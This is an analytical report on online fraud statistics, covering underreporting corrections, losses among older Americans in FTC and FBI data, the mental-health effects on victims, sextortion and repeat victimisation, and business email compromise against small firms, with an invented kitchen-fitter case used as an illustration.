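Older Americans file more fraud reports per person than younger ones do, but about 74% of their reports in 2024 involved no loss. They may be better at spotting scams or more willing to report those they spot. Either way, the number of reports exaggerates how often older people lose money, but reports without losses don't affect the dollar totals.

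It is much less clear whether older people who lose money are more likely to report it. In Raval's nine cases, complaints per victim barely differed between areas with younger and older populations. The question is harder to answer because only about 46% of fraud reports in 2025 gave an age. In an earlier draft, which the FTC cites, Grosz and Raval found that the new website increased reports from older adults the most and also reduced the share of people who left their age blank. The FTC notes that older people may previously have been more likely to omit their age. If they still are, its figures for older adults are too low.

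Relatives, carers or others filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, compared with 2% to 3% for people aged 20 to 59. When someone else reported for a victim aged 80 or over, the median loss was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for everyone in that age group. Large losses at that age seem to come to light when a relative or carer finds them, which suggests that the records miss many victims who have no one checking their accounts.

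### What crime surveys can add

The Crime Survey for England and Wales provides an independent check on police records by asking a random sample of residents about crimes they have experienced, including fraud, whether or not they told the police. Comparing the two gives a reporting rate for ordinary fraud that does not depend on which companies a regulator chose to prosecute.

Like other fraud surveys, though, it will reach very few people who lost their life savings, so it cannot provide the one rate the FTC's range depends on. It also interviews households, not companies.

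The United States has no agreed count of scam victims. Federal agencies have no common definition of scams and no government-wide estimate, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In April 2025 the GAO recommended that the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau develop both. The FBI and the FTC have since raised concerns, including about their differing legal powers and duties. Many poorer countries keep even weaker records.

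### Firms that keep quiet

A company that reports an intrusion may alarm its customers, attract lawsuits and draw regulators' attention. If it has already restored its files from a backup, it may see little to gain from reporting.

The pressure to stay silent probably differs by crime. A firm that has just wired money to a false supplier has a strong reason to call its bank and the FBI within hours, because they may be able to freeze the payment, but one that has paid a ransom has no comparable reason to hurry. Official figures are therefore likely to capture BEC better than ransomware. The FBI's narrow definition of loss already makes ransomware look less costly relative to other crimes, and this gap in reporting is likely to add to that effect.

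The FTC's correction for underreporting covers only consumer fraud, and no one has done for firms what Raval did for consumers. The official totals therefore understate business losses by an unknown amount, and comparing them with the FTC's corrected consumer totals would exaggerate the share that individuals bear.

### The $148 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America gives a single estimate, while the FTC gives a range. The federation estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, based on the $20.8 billion in losses reported to the FBI. This implies that victims reported about 14% of losses. Its estimate of $80.7 billion in cryptocurrency losses, based on $11.4 billion reported, implies the same rate.

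A rate of 14% is plausible. In the FTC's formula, it would give about $104 billion for 2024, well within the agency's range. But the federation does not explain in its press release where the rate comes from, and the estimate of total losses depends almost entirely on it. The FBI's figure implies a total of $42 billion if victims report half of all losses, and $310 billion if they report 6.7%. The federation gives its total to the nearest hundred million dollars, but nobody knows the total nearly that precisely.

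The flat rate also doesn't account for the best-supported finding in this area, that people report large losses more often than small ones, or for differences between kinds of victim. The federation's figures suggest that it multiplied the FBI's whole total, which includes BEC (mostly against organisations) and complaints from abroad. If so, those two categories together make up more than $30 billion of its estimate of what "Americans" lost. The average of $1,009 per household also looks slightly wrong, since it implies about 147 million households and the country has roughly 134 million.

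The estimate is a useful reminder that actual losses are probably several times reported losses. It cannot show whether actual losses are growing, because it multiplies reported losses by a fixed number and so changes whenever reporting does. The 25.8% rise in losses that the federation gives for 2025 only reflects the 26% rise in losses reported to the FBI.

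## Do older people lose more to online fraud?

The claim that older people lose more to fraud can mean that they fall victim more often, lose more money each time, or bear a larger share of total losses as a group. American complaint records support the last two claims but not the first.

### How often older people lose money

In 2025, people aged 60 and over were 14% less likely than people aged 18 to 59 to tell the FTC they had lost money, after adjusting for the size of each group (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). Older adults were also the least likely to report a loss in the agency's 2018 data, according to Advertising Law Updates' *FTC Says Protecting Older Americans is One of Its "Top Priorities"*. As in 2024, most complaints from older people in 2025 involved no loss. According to Rijo, people aged 60 and over filed 469,597 fraud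 reports in 2025, of which about 123,000 involved a loss.

If older victims were 14% less likely than younger ones to file a report, that alone would explain the 14% gap, and the two groups would be losing money equally often. Such a difference in reporting seems unlikely, because older people take the trouble to report scams in which they lost no money, and Raval found that complaints per victim barely varied with the age of an area's population. But more than half of fraud reports don't include an age, so the safest reading is that older people lose money to fraud about as often as younger people, or somewhat less.

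Sources disagree about which age group is defrauded more often. A House committee report found that scams now affect younger adults at nearly twice the rate of seniors, according to FindKnowDo's *House Committee Report Calls Fraud Scams a National Crisis*. But in a survey of 1,696 adults by AARP, which campaigns for Americans over 50, 41% of people aged 50 and over said they had been victims of fraud, compared with 35% of people aged 18 to 49.

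The AARP figures count people who have had money stolen or personal information misused, apparently at any time in their lives. A 65-year-old has been an adult about three times as long as a 34-year-old. If both had faced the same risk every year, the share of victims should be much more than six percentage points higher in the older group, unless most of the fraud is recent. The survey is therefore compatible with a lower yearly risk for older people.

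### How much they lose, and what share of the total

The median loss that older people reported to the FTC stayed at about $900 in 2025. For people aged 80 and over it was $2,000, up 21% in a year and the highest of any age group. Losses above $100,000 made up 6% of older people's loss reports and 70% of the money they reported losing. The number of these reports rose from 1,136 in 2020 to 6,769 in 2025, while the total number of loss reports from older people rose by less than 80%. Per person, Americans aged 60 and over reported losses this large at more than double the rate of younger adults, up from nearly double in 2024, but fewer than one older American in 10,000 reported one.

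The FBI received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 and over in 2025, with losses of $7.75 billion. Of these people, 12,444 lost more than $100,000. The FBI's total is more than twice the FTC's $3 billion, partly because nearly four-fifths of the FBI's complaints can be assigned to an age group, compared with 46% of the FTC's fraud reports. The FBI's total also includes $568 million from business email compromise. The FTC left out complaints it received from the FBI in its 2024 analysis by age, so the two figures for older people probably overlap much less than the national totals do. Some victims will still have complained to both agencies.

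The table shows the FBI's figures for each age group. The columns per resident use rounded population figures and are approximate.

| Age | Complaints | Complaints per 100,000 residents | Reported loss | Loss per complaint | Loss per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 112,069 | 250 | $0.56 billion | $5,000 | $13 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | 330 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 | $37 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | 400 | $2.96 billion | $17,700 | $70 |
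| 50–59 | 124,820 | 300 | $3.7 billion | $29,600 | $90 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | 250 | $7.75 billion | $38,500 | $97 |

People over 60 filed the most complaints and lost the most money of any age group, CyberScoop notes. But the FBI puts everyone from 60 to 100 into one group of about 80 million people, roughly twice the size of any of the ten-year groups. Relative to population, people in their forties filed the most complaints, and people over 60 filed no more than people in their twenties.

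People aged 60 and over bear a disproportionate share of the losses. They are about 30% of American adults, but they bore 37% of all losses reported to the FBI, or 46% of the losses for which the victim's age is known. Yet their loss per resident is only slightly higher than that of people in their fifties, and a small error in the population figures or a small difference in how often each group reports losses could reverse the order. The gap between people over 50 and people under 40 is much larger.

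### Complaints rose by 37% and losses by 59%

Some outlets have confused the increase in losses with the increase in complaints among people over 60 in the FBI's data for 2025. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives losses of $7.7 billion, "up 37% from 2024", but 37% is the increase in complaints. The mistake hides a rise of about 16% in the average loss per complaint.

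Different crimes drove the increases in complaints and losses. Phishing and spoofing complaints from older people more than doubled, from 23,252 to 48,064, and made up nearly half of the additional complaints, but they accounted for only about $57 million of the additional losses. The FBI counted just 2,856 such complaints in 2023, and changes in how people report or how the FBI sorts complaints probably explain part of the seventeenfold rise over two years.

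Investment fraud accounted for nearly 60% of the additional losses. Older people's complaints about it rose 79%, to 16,926, while the average loss rose only 7%, to about $208,000. So most of the growth in losses came from more older people reporting investment fraud.

### Savings and the type of scam

The simplest explanation for larger losses is that older people have more to steal. Another is that they encounter more expensive kinds of scam. The FBI breaks down losses by age within each type of crime, so we can compare the two explanations. The next table gives the average loss per complaint for four of these types.

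| Age | Investment | Romance | Tech support | Government impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | $27,000 | $13,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| 30–39 | $51,000 | $17,000 | $25,000 | $15,000 |
| 40–49 | $84,000 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $9,000 |
| 50–59 | $137,000 | $35,000 | $51,000 | $15,000 |
| 60 and over | $208,000 | $57,000 | $49,000 | $48,000 |

At least three-quarters of the gap in average losses between people over 60 and people in their thirties arises because the older group loses more within the same type of crime. The groups also experience different mixes of crimes, which explains 7% of the gap if the calculation applies the older group's mix to both groups, and 22% if it applies the younger group's mix.

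Investment fraud fits the savings explanation best. The average loss rises with each decade of age and is already five times as high for people in their fifties as for those in their twenties, much as one would expect if scammers take what people have. The increase begins at 30, so frailty or old age can't explain it.

Savings explain losses to government impersonation less well. The average loss stays at or below about $15,000 until age 60 and then triples, even though people in their fifties have far more savings than people in their twenties. One possible reason is that Americans generally can't withdraw from retirement accounts without a penalty until age 59½. Another is that a larger share of complainants aged 60 and over lost money, since the averages include complaints with no loss.

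Tech support scams are the clearest case in which older people are victims more often, which is the main reason they lose more to these scams. They lost no more per complaint than people in their forties, but they filed about twice as many complaints relative to population. In the FTC's data for 2025, older people were more than four times as likely as younger adults to report losing money to a tech support scam, about twice as likely to report a loss to a prize or lottery scam, and 48% more likely to report a loss to a romance scam.

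### The telephone

Scams that began with a phone call cost older victims a median of $3,000 in 2025, while those that began on social media cost a median of $599. These medians cover different kinds of fraud, so the gap doesn't show that phone calls are more persuasive than messages. In 2024, 40% of the phone scams in which older people lost money involved someone posing as a business, and 23% involved someone posing as the government. The most common social media loss was an online purchase, which usually costs much less than losing one's savings.

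Phone calls suit scams that depend on keeping the victim frightened and away from advice. Almazora describes callers who coach victims on what to say to bank staff. Some callers direct the victim to a cryptocurrency kiosk, a machine that turns cash into digital currency. People over 60 filed 46% of the complaints to the FBI about these kiosks in 2025 and lost $257 million, two-thirds of the total losses.

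Among people aged 80 and over, the FTC found that scams starting with a phone call caused far more losses in 2024 than those starting any other way. For older people as a whole, scams starting on social media caused larger losses than those starting with a call, with $750 million reported in 2025, about 12 times as much as in 2020. Investment scams made up more than half of the 2025 total.

### Isolation

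Someone who lives alone may be more willing to trust a friendly stranger and has nobody at home to question a large transfer. This isolation should matter most in romance scams. People over 60 bore 63% of the romance scam losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

But romance scams accounted for only about 13% of the losses older people reported to the FTC, or $384 million of $3 billion. Isolation could explain a much larger share only if it also made people easier to deceive in investment and impersonation scams. That is plausible, particularly when the fraud begins as a friendship, but neither agency breaks down losses by whether the victim lived alone.

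### Cognitive decline

Trouble with money is a well-known early sign of dementia, so some large losses presumably happen to people whose dementia is still unnoticed. Complaint data suggest that this is a minor cause of the overall age gap, but perhaps an important one after 80. Dementia is rare before 60, and average losses have already risen several times over by then. If failing judgement were common enough to explain most of the gap, older people should also report losing money more often than younger people, but they do not.

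In the FTC's data for 2023, the median loss was $804 for people in their seventies and $1,450 for people aged 80 and over. Savings are a poor explanation for that jump, because typical household wealth in the United States stops rising around retirement. Cognitive decline might explain it, as might the greater role of phone scams at that age. The two could also work together, since someone who loses track of a conversation will find it harder to resist a caller who spends an hour insisting that the bank has been hacked.

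The large losses that relatives and carers report for older people could reflect cognitive decline, but they would also appear if physically frail victims asked a relative or carer to file the complaint. Complaints cover only people who have encountered a scam, and they don't record the victim's memory or judgement beforehand. To separate the causes, researchers would need to test people's cognition first and then record who later loses money.

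### Losses compared with wealth

By a rough comparison, older victims lose about the same share of their wealth as young ones, or a little less. The average loss per complaint to the FBI was nearly eight times as high for people over 60 as for people in their twenties. But in the Survey of Consumer Finances, the typical household headed by someone aged 65 to 74 has roughly ten times the wealth of one headed by someone under 35.

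In the FTC's 2024 data, older victims also had higher median losses when someone else filed the report for them. The median was $549 for people in their twenties and $6,000 for people aged 80 and over, about eleven times as much. These cases are unusual, though, and nobody knows how much the victims owned.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Much of an older household's wealth is its home, which a scammer can't easily take, so the share of accessible savings lost may be higher than the share of total wealth. Young people who lose money may also be richer or poorer than others their age. Still, the comparison shows that the dollar gap between old and young is not, by itself, evidence that older people lose a larger share of their wealth.

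It also provides little information about the largest losses. The older people who reported losing over $100,000 to the FTC in 2025 lost an average of about $310,000. They must have been richer than most to have that much available, but a household would need more than $1.2 million for a loss of that size to be less than a quarter of its wealth.

All these figures are American, and the age pattern may differ elsewhere. Many Americans hold their retirement savings in accounts they can empty with a few instructions. Where retired people live mainly on a state pension, a scammer could take less at once, so losses might rise less steeply with age.

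### Time to recover

Having few working years left makes a loss harder to repair, though not larger. Suppose someone loses $100,000 of retirement savings that would have grown by 3% a year after inflation, and wants to replace both the savings and the lost growth by 65. At 35, this takes about $5,100 a year for 30 years. At 60, it takes about $21,800 a year for five years, which few people could manage on an ordinary wage. A 75-year-old who loses the same amount will probably have to live on less.

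The younger victim also loses 30 years of growth, which at that rate would have turned $100,000 into about $243,000, so the early loss is bigger in money available at 65. But the younger victim has three decades to work more, spend less or retire later, and can spread the loss over enough years to avoid hardship in any of them. Age therefore matters to whether a loss is catastrophic, even when old and young victims lose the same share of their wealth.

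Victims of any age recover little by waiting for the authorities. The FTC passed 680 high-loss reports to the FBI in 2025. The FBI's recovery team could act on 200 of them, and banks froze $10.8 million. By comparison, older people reported roughly $2.1 billion in six-figure losses to the FTC alone.

### What the "vulnerable elder" picture gets wrong

Older people lose more money to investment scams than to any other kind of fraud, but the FTC found in 2024 that they were "much less likely" than younger adults to report such losses. Relative to population, people in their forties and fifties complained to the FBI about investment fraud roughly one and a half times as often as people over 60. Older victims usually lose more, however.

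Younger adults also lose money more often to online shopping fraud and job scams. In a job scam, the victim may do simple tasks in an app, watch imaginary earnings build up, and then be told to pay a deposit to withdraw them. The age gap is wider for sextortion, in which an offender threatens to publish intimate images. In 2025 the FBI received 22,061 submissions about sextortion from people in their twenties and 6,121 from people over 60, about a sixfold difference relative to population. The younger group reported losing $7.3 million, half as much as the older group, so ranking them by money lost would make older people look more affected than younger people.

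People over 60 are also a varied group. Many in their sixties still work, and some run companies. People over 60 made 4,566 complaints about business email compromise in 2025, with an average loss of about $124,000. A 62-year-old owner who pays a false invoice has fallen for a crime that works equally well on a 35-year-old finance clerk. The loss counts as "elder fraud" under the FBI's definition, but the kind of remedy that label suggests, such as warning talks at a senior centre, would probably not have helped.

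The stereotype of the older victim is closer to the truth for tech support and prize scams, and for people over 80, whose typical loss is the highest of any age group. A relative who sees their bank statements or a bank that questions an unusual transfer could help them a lot. But protection that starts only at 60 would miss people in their fifties, who reported $3.7 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Many of them have only a few working years left to earn the money back.

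## What does fraud do to victims beyond the money?

In April 1985, about 450 investors in the American north-west learned that the offshore bank holding their investments was a fraud and their money was gone. Most worked for or had recently retired from one electronics firm, and a trusted former manager there had run the scheme. *Victims of Fraud* (Ganzini, McFarland and Bloom, 1990) reports psychiatric interviews with 77 of the victims and 66 local people of similar age and sex. In the 20 months after the loss, 29% of the victims had an episode of major depression, compared with 2% of the other group. Generalised anxiety disorder (persistent, excessive worry) affected 45% of the victims and 15% of the others. Five victims developed suicidal thoughts.

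The scheme ran offline, but its fake bank worked much like a fake cryptocurrency platform, and its victims' losses were similar to the large losses in today's complaint records. Almost half of the victims lost more than $40,000, or roughly $120,000 at current prices. About half of those who became depressed still had symptoms six months after the loss. Ganzini and her colleagues suspected a chain of further troubles, such as losing a home or falling behind on debts and taxes.

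The 77 were only a sixth of the investors, and distressed people may have been more willing to talk. But even if the other 373 had become depressed only as often as the comparison group, the rate among all 450 would have been between 6% and 7%. That is about three times the comparison group's rate, which is based on just one or two people who became depressed.

In *Mental health and psychosocial sequelae of fraud victimization*, a review of 21 studies, Bai, Ho and colleagues (2026) write that fraud victims' distress matches that of violent crime victims and sometimes exceeds it. This claim comes from the study by Ganzini and her colleagues, who did not interview any victims of violence but compared their results with other research. That research included a study of 60 women, 38% of whom had major depression within six weeks of being raped. Those women were 23 on average, while the investors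 in Ganzini's study were 53. Both crimes can cause serious illness, but the comparison can't show that they cause it equally often.

### How common the harm is

Most frauds are much smaller than this one, and most victims are less badly affected. ONS, the UK's statistics office, asks fraud victims about emotional effects in the Crime Survey for England and Wales. In the year to March 2025, 71% reported some emotional impact. The most common kinds were annoyance (75%) and anger (49%), while 23% lost confidence or felt vulnerable. Those must be percentages of the people who reported an impact, since 75% is more than 71%, so about one victim in six lost confidence or felt vulnerable.

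In the 2019–20 survey, about 45% of victims said the fraud had affected them just a little, 20% quite a lot and 8% very much. With 3.7 million incidents that year, 8% comes to nearly 300,000 incidents.

Estimates of serious harm vary widely. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2026) analysed answers from 5,887 people who said someone had tricked them online at some point in their lives. Some 28% said they had lost trust as a result, and 18% said the fraud had not affected them at all. The shares reporting mental health problems, physical illness, disruption to family life and financial difficulties were each 6% or less. FRA concludes that 63% of victims suffered a negative impact, but it counts changes in online behaviour as negative, and some of these, such as checking a shop before paying, may be improvements.

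For *Non-Traditional Costs of Financial Fraud* (2015), the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education charity, commissioned an online survey of 600 people who believed they had lost money to financial fraud. Half reported serious stress, 35% serious depression and 24% serious physical health problems. Serious damage to relationships, such as divorce or separation, was reported by 21%.

The figures differ partly because FRA included people who had only given away personal data, whereas the American respondents had all lost money and described their worst incident. But some of the American answers are hard to believe. Among respondents aged 25 to 34, 26% said they had paid for a private detective or investigator. About 9% of all respondents said the fraud had led them to declare bankruptcy, although only 24% had lost $5,000 or more. Any respondents who ticked every box would have inflated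 the symptom figures too, and the survey had no comparison group to reveal this. For ordinary online fraud, the European figures are probably closer to the truth.

### Whether fraud causes the harm

When a survey finds more depression or loneliness among fraud victims, some of it was probably there before the fraud. FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, reports that socially isolated people are more likely to lose money once a scammer has reached them. In *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization*, Leguizamon, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2026) used data from a long-running American study of older people and found that those who felt more financially vulnerable in 2018 were more likely to report fraud in 2022 (odds ratio 1.62).

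Researchers usually adjust for other differences between victims and non-victims. *Scams and Subjective Wellbeing*, by the British consumer organisation Which?, does this using Crime Survey answers from 17,186 people, including 1,094 fraud victims. It adjusts for age, education, social grade and other characteristics linked to wellbeing.

Lin, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Associations Between Financial Fraud Victimization and Depressive Symptoms, Loneliness, and Suicidality*, compared 839 Taiwanese people aged 18 to 25 who had lost money to fraud in the past five years with 925 who had not. They recruited both groups through advertisements on a social media platform. The table shows how much of each difference between the groups remained after adjustment for sex, age, education, working memory and impulse control.

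| Outcome | Difference before adjustment | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction, 0–10 (Which?) | 0.3 lower | 0.17 lower |
| Depressive symptoms, 0–30 (Lin and colleagues) | 2.4 higher | 1.0 higher |
| Odds of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past month (Lin and colleagues) | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

Adjustment removed roughly half of the first two differences. Some of what remains may not be due to the fraud, because neither study had data on how its victims felt beforehand. In the Taiwan study, participants rated their own memory and self-control, and depression worsens both, so adjusting for these ratings may also have removed part of the fraud's effect.

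Which? has another argument that fraud lowers wellbeing, rather than low wellbeing making people more likely to be defrauded. Victims were less satisfied, less happy and more anxious than other people, but about equally likely to find what they did in life worthwhile. Which? reasons that if unhappy people were simply more likely to be defrauded, victims would have scored worse on all four measures. This is suggestive at best, since an anxious person may be easier to frighten into a payment and still find life worthwhile.

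The Oregon study deals with reverse causation better. Before the loss, the investors had no more history of mental disorder than the comparison group. Most were married, and they had many friends, through whom they heard about the scheme, so loneliness can't explain what followed. The study's main weakness is that it relied on people's memories of earlier illness.

A stronger design would measure the same people's health before and after a fraud and compare the change with that among non-victims. Bai and colleagues list only one longitudinal study among their 21, a Chinese survey of 21,803 people, and it measured trust in others, which fell after fraud. Even a before-and-after comparison can mislead if a bereavement between two interviews both harms someone's health and makes them more vulnerable to scammers.

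Losing a large sum to fraud probably causes depression in a sizeable minority of victims. The average effect of small frauds, which are much more common, is modest and still uncertain.

### Turning unhappiness into pounds

Which? also put a monetary value on victims' lower life satisfaction. Analysts using this method estimate how much satisfaction rises with income, in this case from an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical options. They then estimate how far satisfaction falls among fraud victims. The value of the harm is the extra income an average victim would need to offset that fall.

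Such work usually assumes that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, as utility does in the earlier welfare formula when η = 1. Someone whose satisfaction has fallen by d points then needs extra yearly income of

M × (e^(d/β) − 1),

where M is current income and β is the strength of income's effect on satisfaction. With M at about £27,000 and β at about 1.9, this formula comes close to Which?'s results. Its central estimate is £2,509 per victim, and the 95% confidence interval runs from £438 to £4,732. Multiplied by 3.7 million incidents, the central estimate gives a national total of £9.3 billion a year, with a range of £1.6 billion to £17.5 billion.

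The estimate depends heavily on β, the effect of income on satisfaction. If β were half as large, each victim's harm would be valued at about £5,200, even though nobody would feel any worse. The smaller the effect of income, the more money it takes to offset the same loss of satisfaction. Which? also tried a method from Treasury guidance that is partly based on the value of health, and got about £2,000.

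Multiplying by incidents probably makes the total too high, because it counts repeat victims more than once. In the Which? sample, 6.4% of people were victims, which would be about 3 million adults in England and Wales and a total a little under £8 billion. But the survey covers only frauds in the past year, so the estimate leaves out any harm that lasts longer. Adding the £9.3 billion to financial losses would also count some of the harm twice, since victims are less satisfied partly because they have less money.

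In Which?'s data, victims who did not get their money back scored 0.49 points lower on life satisfaction than those who did. The average loss was only about £600. By the income formula, losing that much a year should lower satisfaction by about 0.04 points, a twelfth of the actual gap.

One explanation is that losing money to a thief hurts far more than earning less. Another is that the two groups differed from the start. Victims who already had poor mental health were less likely to get their money back, as the title of Which?'s *Fraud victims with mental health issues less likely to be reimbursed* indicates. Both explanations are probably partly right, so reimbursement can't account for all of the 0.49 points. For victims who had not lost money, the gap with non-victims was small enough to be due to chance.

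### The sum lost and the victim's means

Bai and colleagues conclude that harm depends less on the amount lost than on manipulation and betrayal. They rely partly on two Spanish studies in which victims had worse health "independent of" the size of the loss. This means their health was worse even after allowing for how much they had lost, but the amount may still have made a difference.

In the FINRA Foundation's survey, the number of serious effects rose with the amount lost. Respondents who lost up to $500 reported an average of 2.0 effects out of ten, those who lost between $500 and $5,000 reported 3.6, and those who lost more reported 4.7. Losses in the top group were at least ten times as large as those in the bottom group, but the number of effects was only a little more than twice as high, so small thefts seem to do more harm per dollar than large ones.

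The same survey offers indirect evidence that harm depends on the share of their means that victims lose. Of respondents with household incomes under $25,000, 16% had lost $5,000 or more, compared with 30% of those with incomes of $75,000 and above. Yet the number of serious effects did not differ by income, so poorer victims had apparently suffered as much from smaller losses.

Ganzini and her colleagues came closer to testing this directly. They found that the size of the loss, the fall in the victim's financial resources and a history of depression were among the strongest predictors of depression. Having friends to confide in made no measurable difference. Some victims lose a very large share of what they have. Lin and colleagues report that one in ten of the British victims interviewed by telephone by Button, Lewis and Tapley (2014) had lost more than a year's household income.

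Modic and Anderson (2015), whose study Which? summarises, found that romance scams, advance-fee frauds and fake accommodation scams do more emotional damage than either the amount lost or the victim's means would predict. Victims of romance scams, for example, also lose a relationship they believed was real, which reimbursement can't restore.

The share of a victim's means that was lost is probably a better guide to harm than the amount, at least within one type of fraud. But a threshold for catastrophic loss would still exclude a pensioner who sent $800 to a scammer posing as a fiancé and then stopped trusting people.

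### Shame and blame

In authorised payment fraud the victim makes the transfer, so victims and the people around them can easily treat the crime as the victim's mistake. In the FINRA Foundation's survey, 47% of victims blamed themselves and 50% felt ashamed. Younger victims felt shame more often than those aged 55 and over.

Shame keeps some victims from reporting fraud, but more stay silent because they see no point in reporting it. Among respondents who had not told the authorities, 48% said reporting would have made no difference, and 29% said they were embarrassed. A kinder reception would help those who are embarrassed, but those who see no point would need evidence that reporting gets results.

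Institutions can make the distress worse. Bai and colleagues cite interviews in which victims described dismissive or blaming responses from banks and police. *AARP, FINRA Foundation Team Up to Address Victim Blaming in Financial Fraud* argues that everyday language about fraud blames victims and makes people less inclined to see fraud as a crime that deserves justice. This is plausible, and changing the wording of a bank's letters costs little. But different language has not yet been shown to reduce depression or increase reporting.

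### Suicide and the sexual extortion of teenagers

Nobody knows how many people kill themselves because of fraud. Fraud seldom appears in death records, and surveys can't include people who have died. In the Taiwanese study, 6.1% of victims and 2.2% of non-victims reported suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the past month. A single question covered all three, and the fraud could have happened up to five years earlier. Bai and colleagues also list a South Korean study that links fraud to suicide among older people, but they consider the evidence on suicide thin. Most studies are too small to detect such a rare outcome.

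The link between online fraud and suicide is easiest to see in the sexual extortion of teenagers, most often boys. An offender typically poses as a girl online, persuades the victim to send a sexual image, and threatens to show it to his family and classmates unless he pays. The FBI has connected the crime to suicides, some within hours of the first threat.

Sextortion victims usually lose little money. Even among people in their twenties, who have more money to lose, the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 totaled $7.3 million and averaged only about $330 per submission. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at more than $13 million when it assesses safety rules. By that standard, a single suicide is a greater loss than all the money this age group reported losing to sextortion that year.

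For a teenager blackmailed over an image, a few hundred dollars may be all he has, but the threat of exposure does most of the harm. Paying rarely ends the blackmail, because the offender still has the image and now knows that the victim will pay. Reimbursement rules can do a lot for someone who has lost savings, but they offer little protection here. Getting help quickly matters more, as does having an adult the victim is willing to tell. Complaint systems also record these cases poorly, since a boy who dies can't file a report and his parents may never learn of the threat unless someone examines his phone.

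### Repeat victimisation

Fraud victims often become victims again. FRA found that 37% of victims in the EU had experienced more than one type of online fraud. If everyone faced the same risk and 24% of people had been victims at least once, chance alone would make about 13% of those victims repeat victims. The actual figure is nearly three times as high, although FRA notes that one incident can combine two types, as when a fake bank employee offers a fake investment.

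Industry surveys give even higher figures. In *State of Scams in Germany* (2026), a survey of 2,550 adults by the anti-scam alliance GASA, 56% of victims had experienced repeat scams. However, only 7% of the sample had lost money or data, so the 56% is probably based on fewer than 200 people. In GASA's *State of Scams in France* (2026), half of victims said scammers had targeted them again, though they did not necessarily lose money again.

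One reason some people are defrauded repeatedly is that they are always at higher risk. In *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 934 American victims of mass-marketing scams whom law enforcement had identified. Their average age was about 75. Those who were lonelier, answered calls from unknown numbers or talked to telemarketers reported more incidents. If fraud also makes people withdraw from others, each incident could raise the risk of the next, but a single survey can't show whether that happens.

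The other reason is that criminals learn from the first fraud that the victim has money, can be persuaded, and knows roughly how much is missing. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer, an investigator or a government agent offers to get the lost money back for a fee. This is sometimes the original offender and sometimes another criminal who has bought the victim's details. The offer is tempting because the real authorities recover so little. The scam also takes money from people who have less left. A retiree who has lost $80,000 of $100,000 in savings and then pays $5,000 to a fake investigator gives up a quarter of what remains.

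## How heavily do email fraud and intrusion fall on small firms?

A kitchen-fitting firm with ten employees might take in $2 million a year and keep 5% of it, or $100,000, as profit. These figures are assumptions, since revenue and margins vary a lot between trades, but they give a scale for judging the losses that firms report. The case below, about such a firm, is invented but follows a common pattern in business email compromise (BEC).

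### A payment to the wrong account

The bookkeeper is expecting an invoice for $48,000 from a cabinet maker the firm has used for years. It arrives on time, with the right order number and amount, as a reply in her existing email thread with the cabinet maker's sales office. An intruder has been reading that office's mailbox and sent the invoice from it. In the message, the intruder writes that the company has changed banks and gives the new account details. She updates the supplier's record and wires the money.

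Nothing in the firm's accounts looks wrong, because the payment matches a real order. Three weeks later the cabinet maker phones about an overdue bill. The bookkeeper calls her bank, which asks the receiving bank to return the money. She also files a complaint with the FBI, whose recovery team can ask for a freeze. By then the offender has probably moved the money on. Simpson and Moore's *Empirical Analysis of Losses from Business-Email Compromise*, which used losses reported to the FBI in 2017, found that money sent abroad was less likely to be recovered.

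The kitchen fitter still owes $48,000 for the cabinets. Its bank usually won't have to refund the first payment, because the firm ordered the transfer itself. Unless the cabinet maker agrees to share a loss that began in its email account, paying a second time will cost the kitchen fitter almost half a year's profit.

Offenders also pose as company executives, human resources staff, law firms and people in the property trade, according to IC3's *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*. Some ask for employees' payroll or tax records instead of a payment. CyberScoop reports that most of the stolen money is sent by wire transfer.

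In the incidents it acted on in 2025, the FBI's team froze 58% of the money at stake, but those incidents averaged nearly $300,000 each. A firm that lost $48,000 and noticed three weeks later can expect worse odds of having the money frozen.

### What the $3 billion total leaves out

Victims reported $3.05 billion in BEC losses to the FBI for 2025 in 24,768 complaints, a mean of about $123,000 per complaint. In 2024 there were 21,442 complaints and losses of close to $2.8 billion, according to Nacha's *FBI's IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). The total grew because more victims complained, while the mean loss fell slightly from about $130,000. The number of complaints had barely changed between 2023 and 2024.

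A loss of $123,000 would exceed the ten-person firm's annual profit and equal more than three weeks of its spending. But that figure is a mean, and a few very large losses may have pulled it up. The FBI's figures also don't include the size of the victims, so we can't tell from them how much of the $3 billion fell on small firms.

### Breaches by size of firm in Britain

The best evidence by size of firm is British. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's science and technology department (DSIT) and the Home Office, covers 2,112 randomly selected businesses. Ipsos surveyed them by telephone and online between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the size, sector and region of British businesses. The survey leaves out sole traders, the smallest businesses. It also covers charities, 28% of which had noticed a breach or attack in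 the past year.

In the survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack. The share rose with firm size, from 42% of micro firms (one to nine employees) to 46% of small firms (10 to 49), 65% of medium firms (50 to 249) and 69% of large ones. However, the survey counts a fraudulent email as an attack even if nobody falls for it. Of the businesses that reported any breach or attack, 51% had experienced only phishing.

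Large firms have more inboxes to attack and more staff whom an offender can impersonate. They are also more likely to have software or specialists that detect attacks, and DSIT suggests that some smaller firms miss them. Firms' answers may depend heavily on what people notice, as a rough calculation shows. If 42% of five-person firms receive an attack in a year, and every employee has the same independent chance of receiving one, that chance is about 10%. At least one employee in a 50-person firm would then almost certainly receive one, yet only 65% of medium firms reported any.

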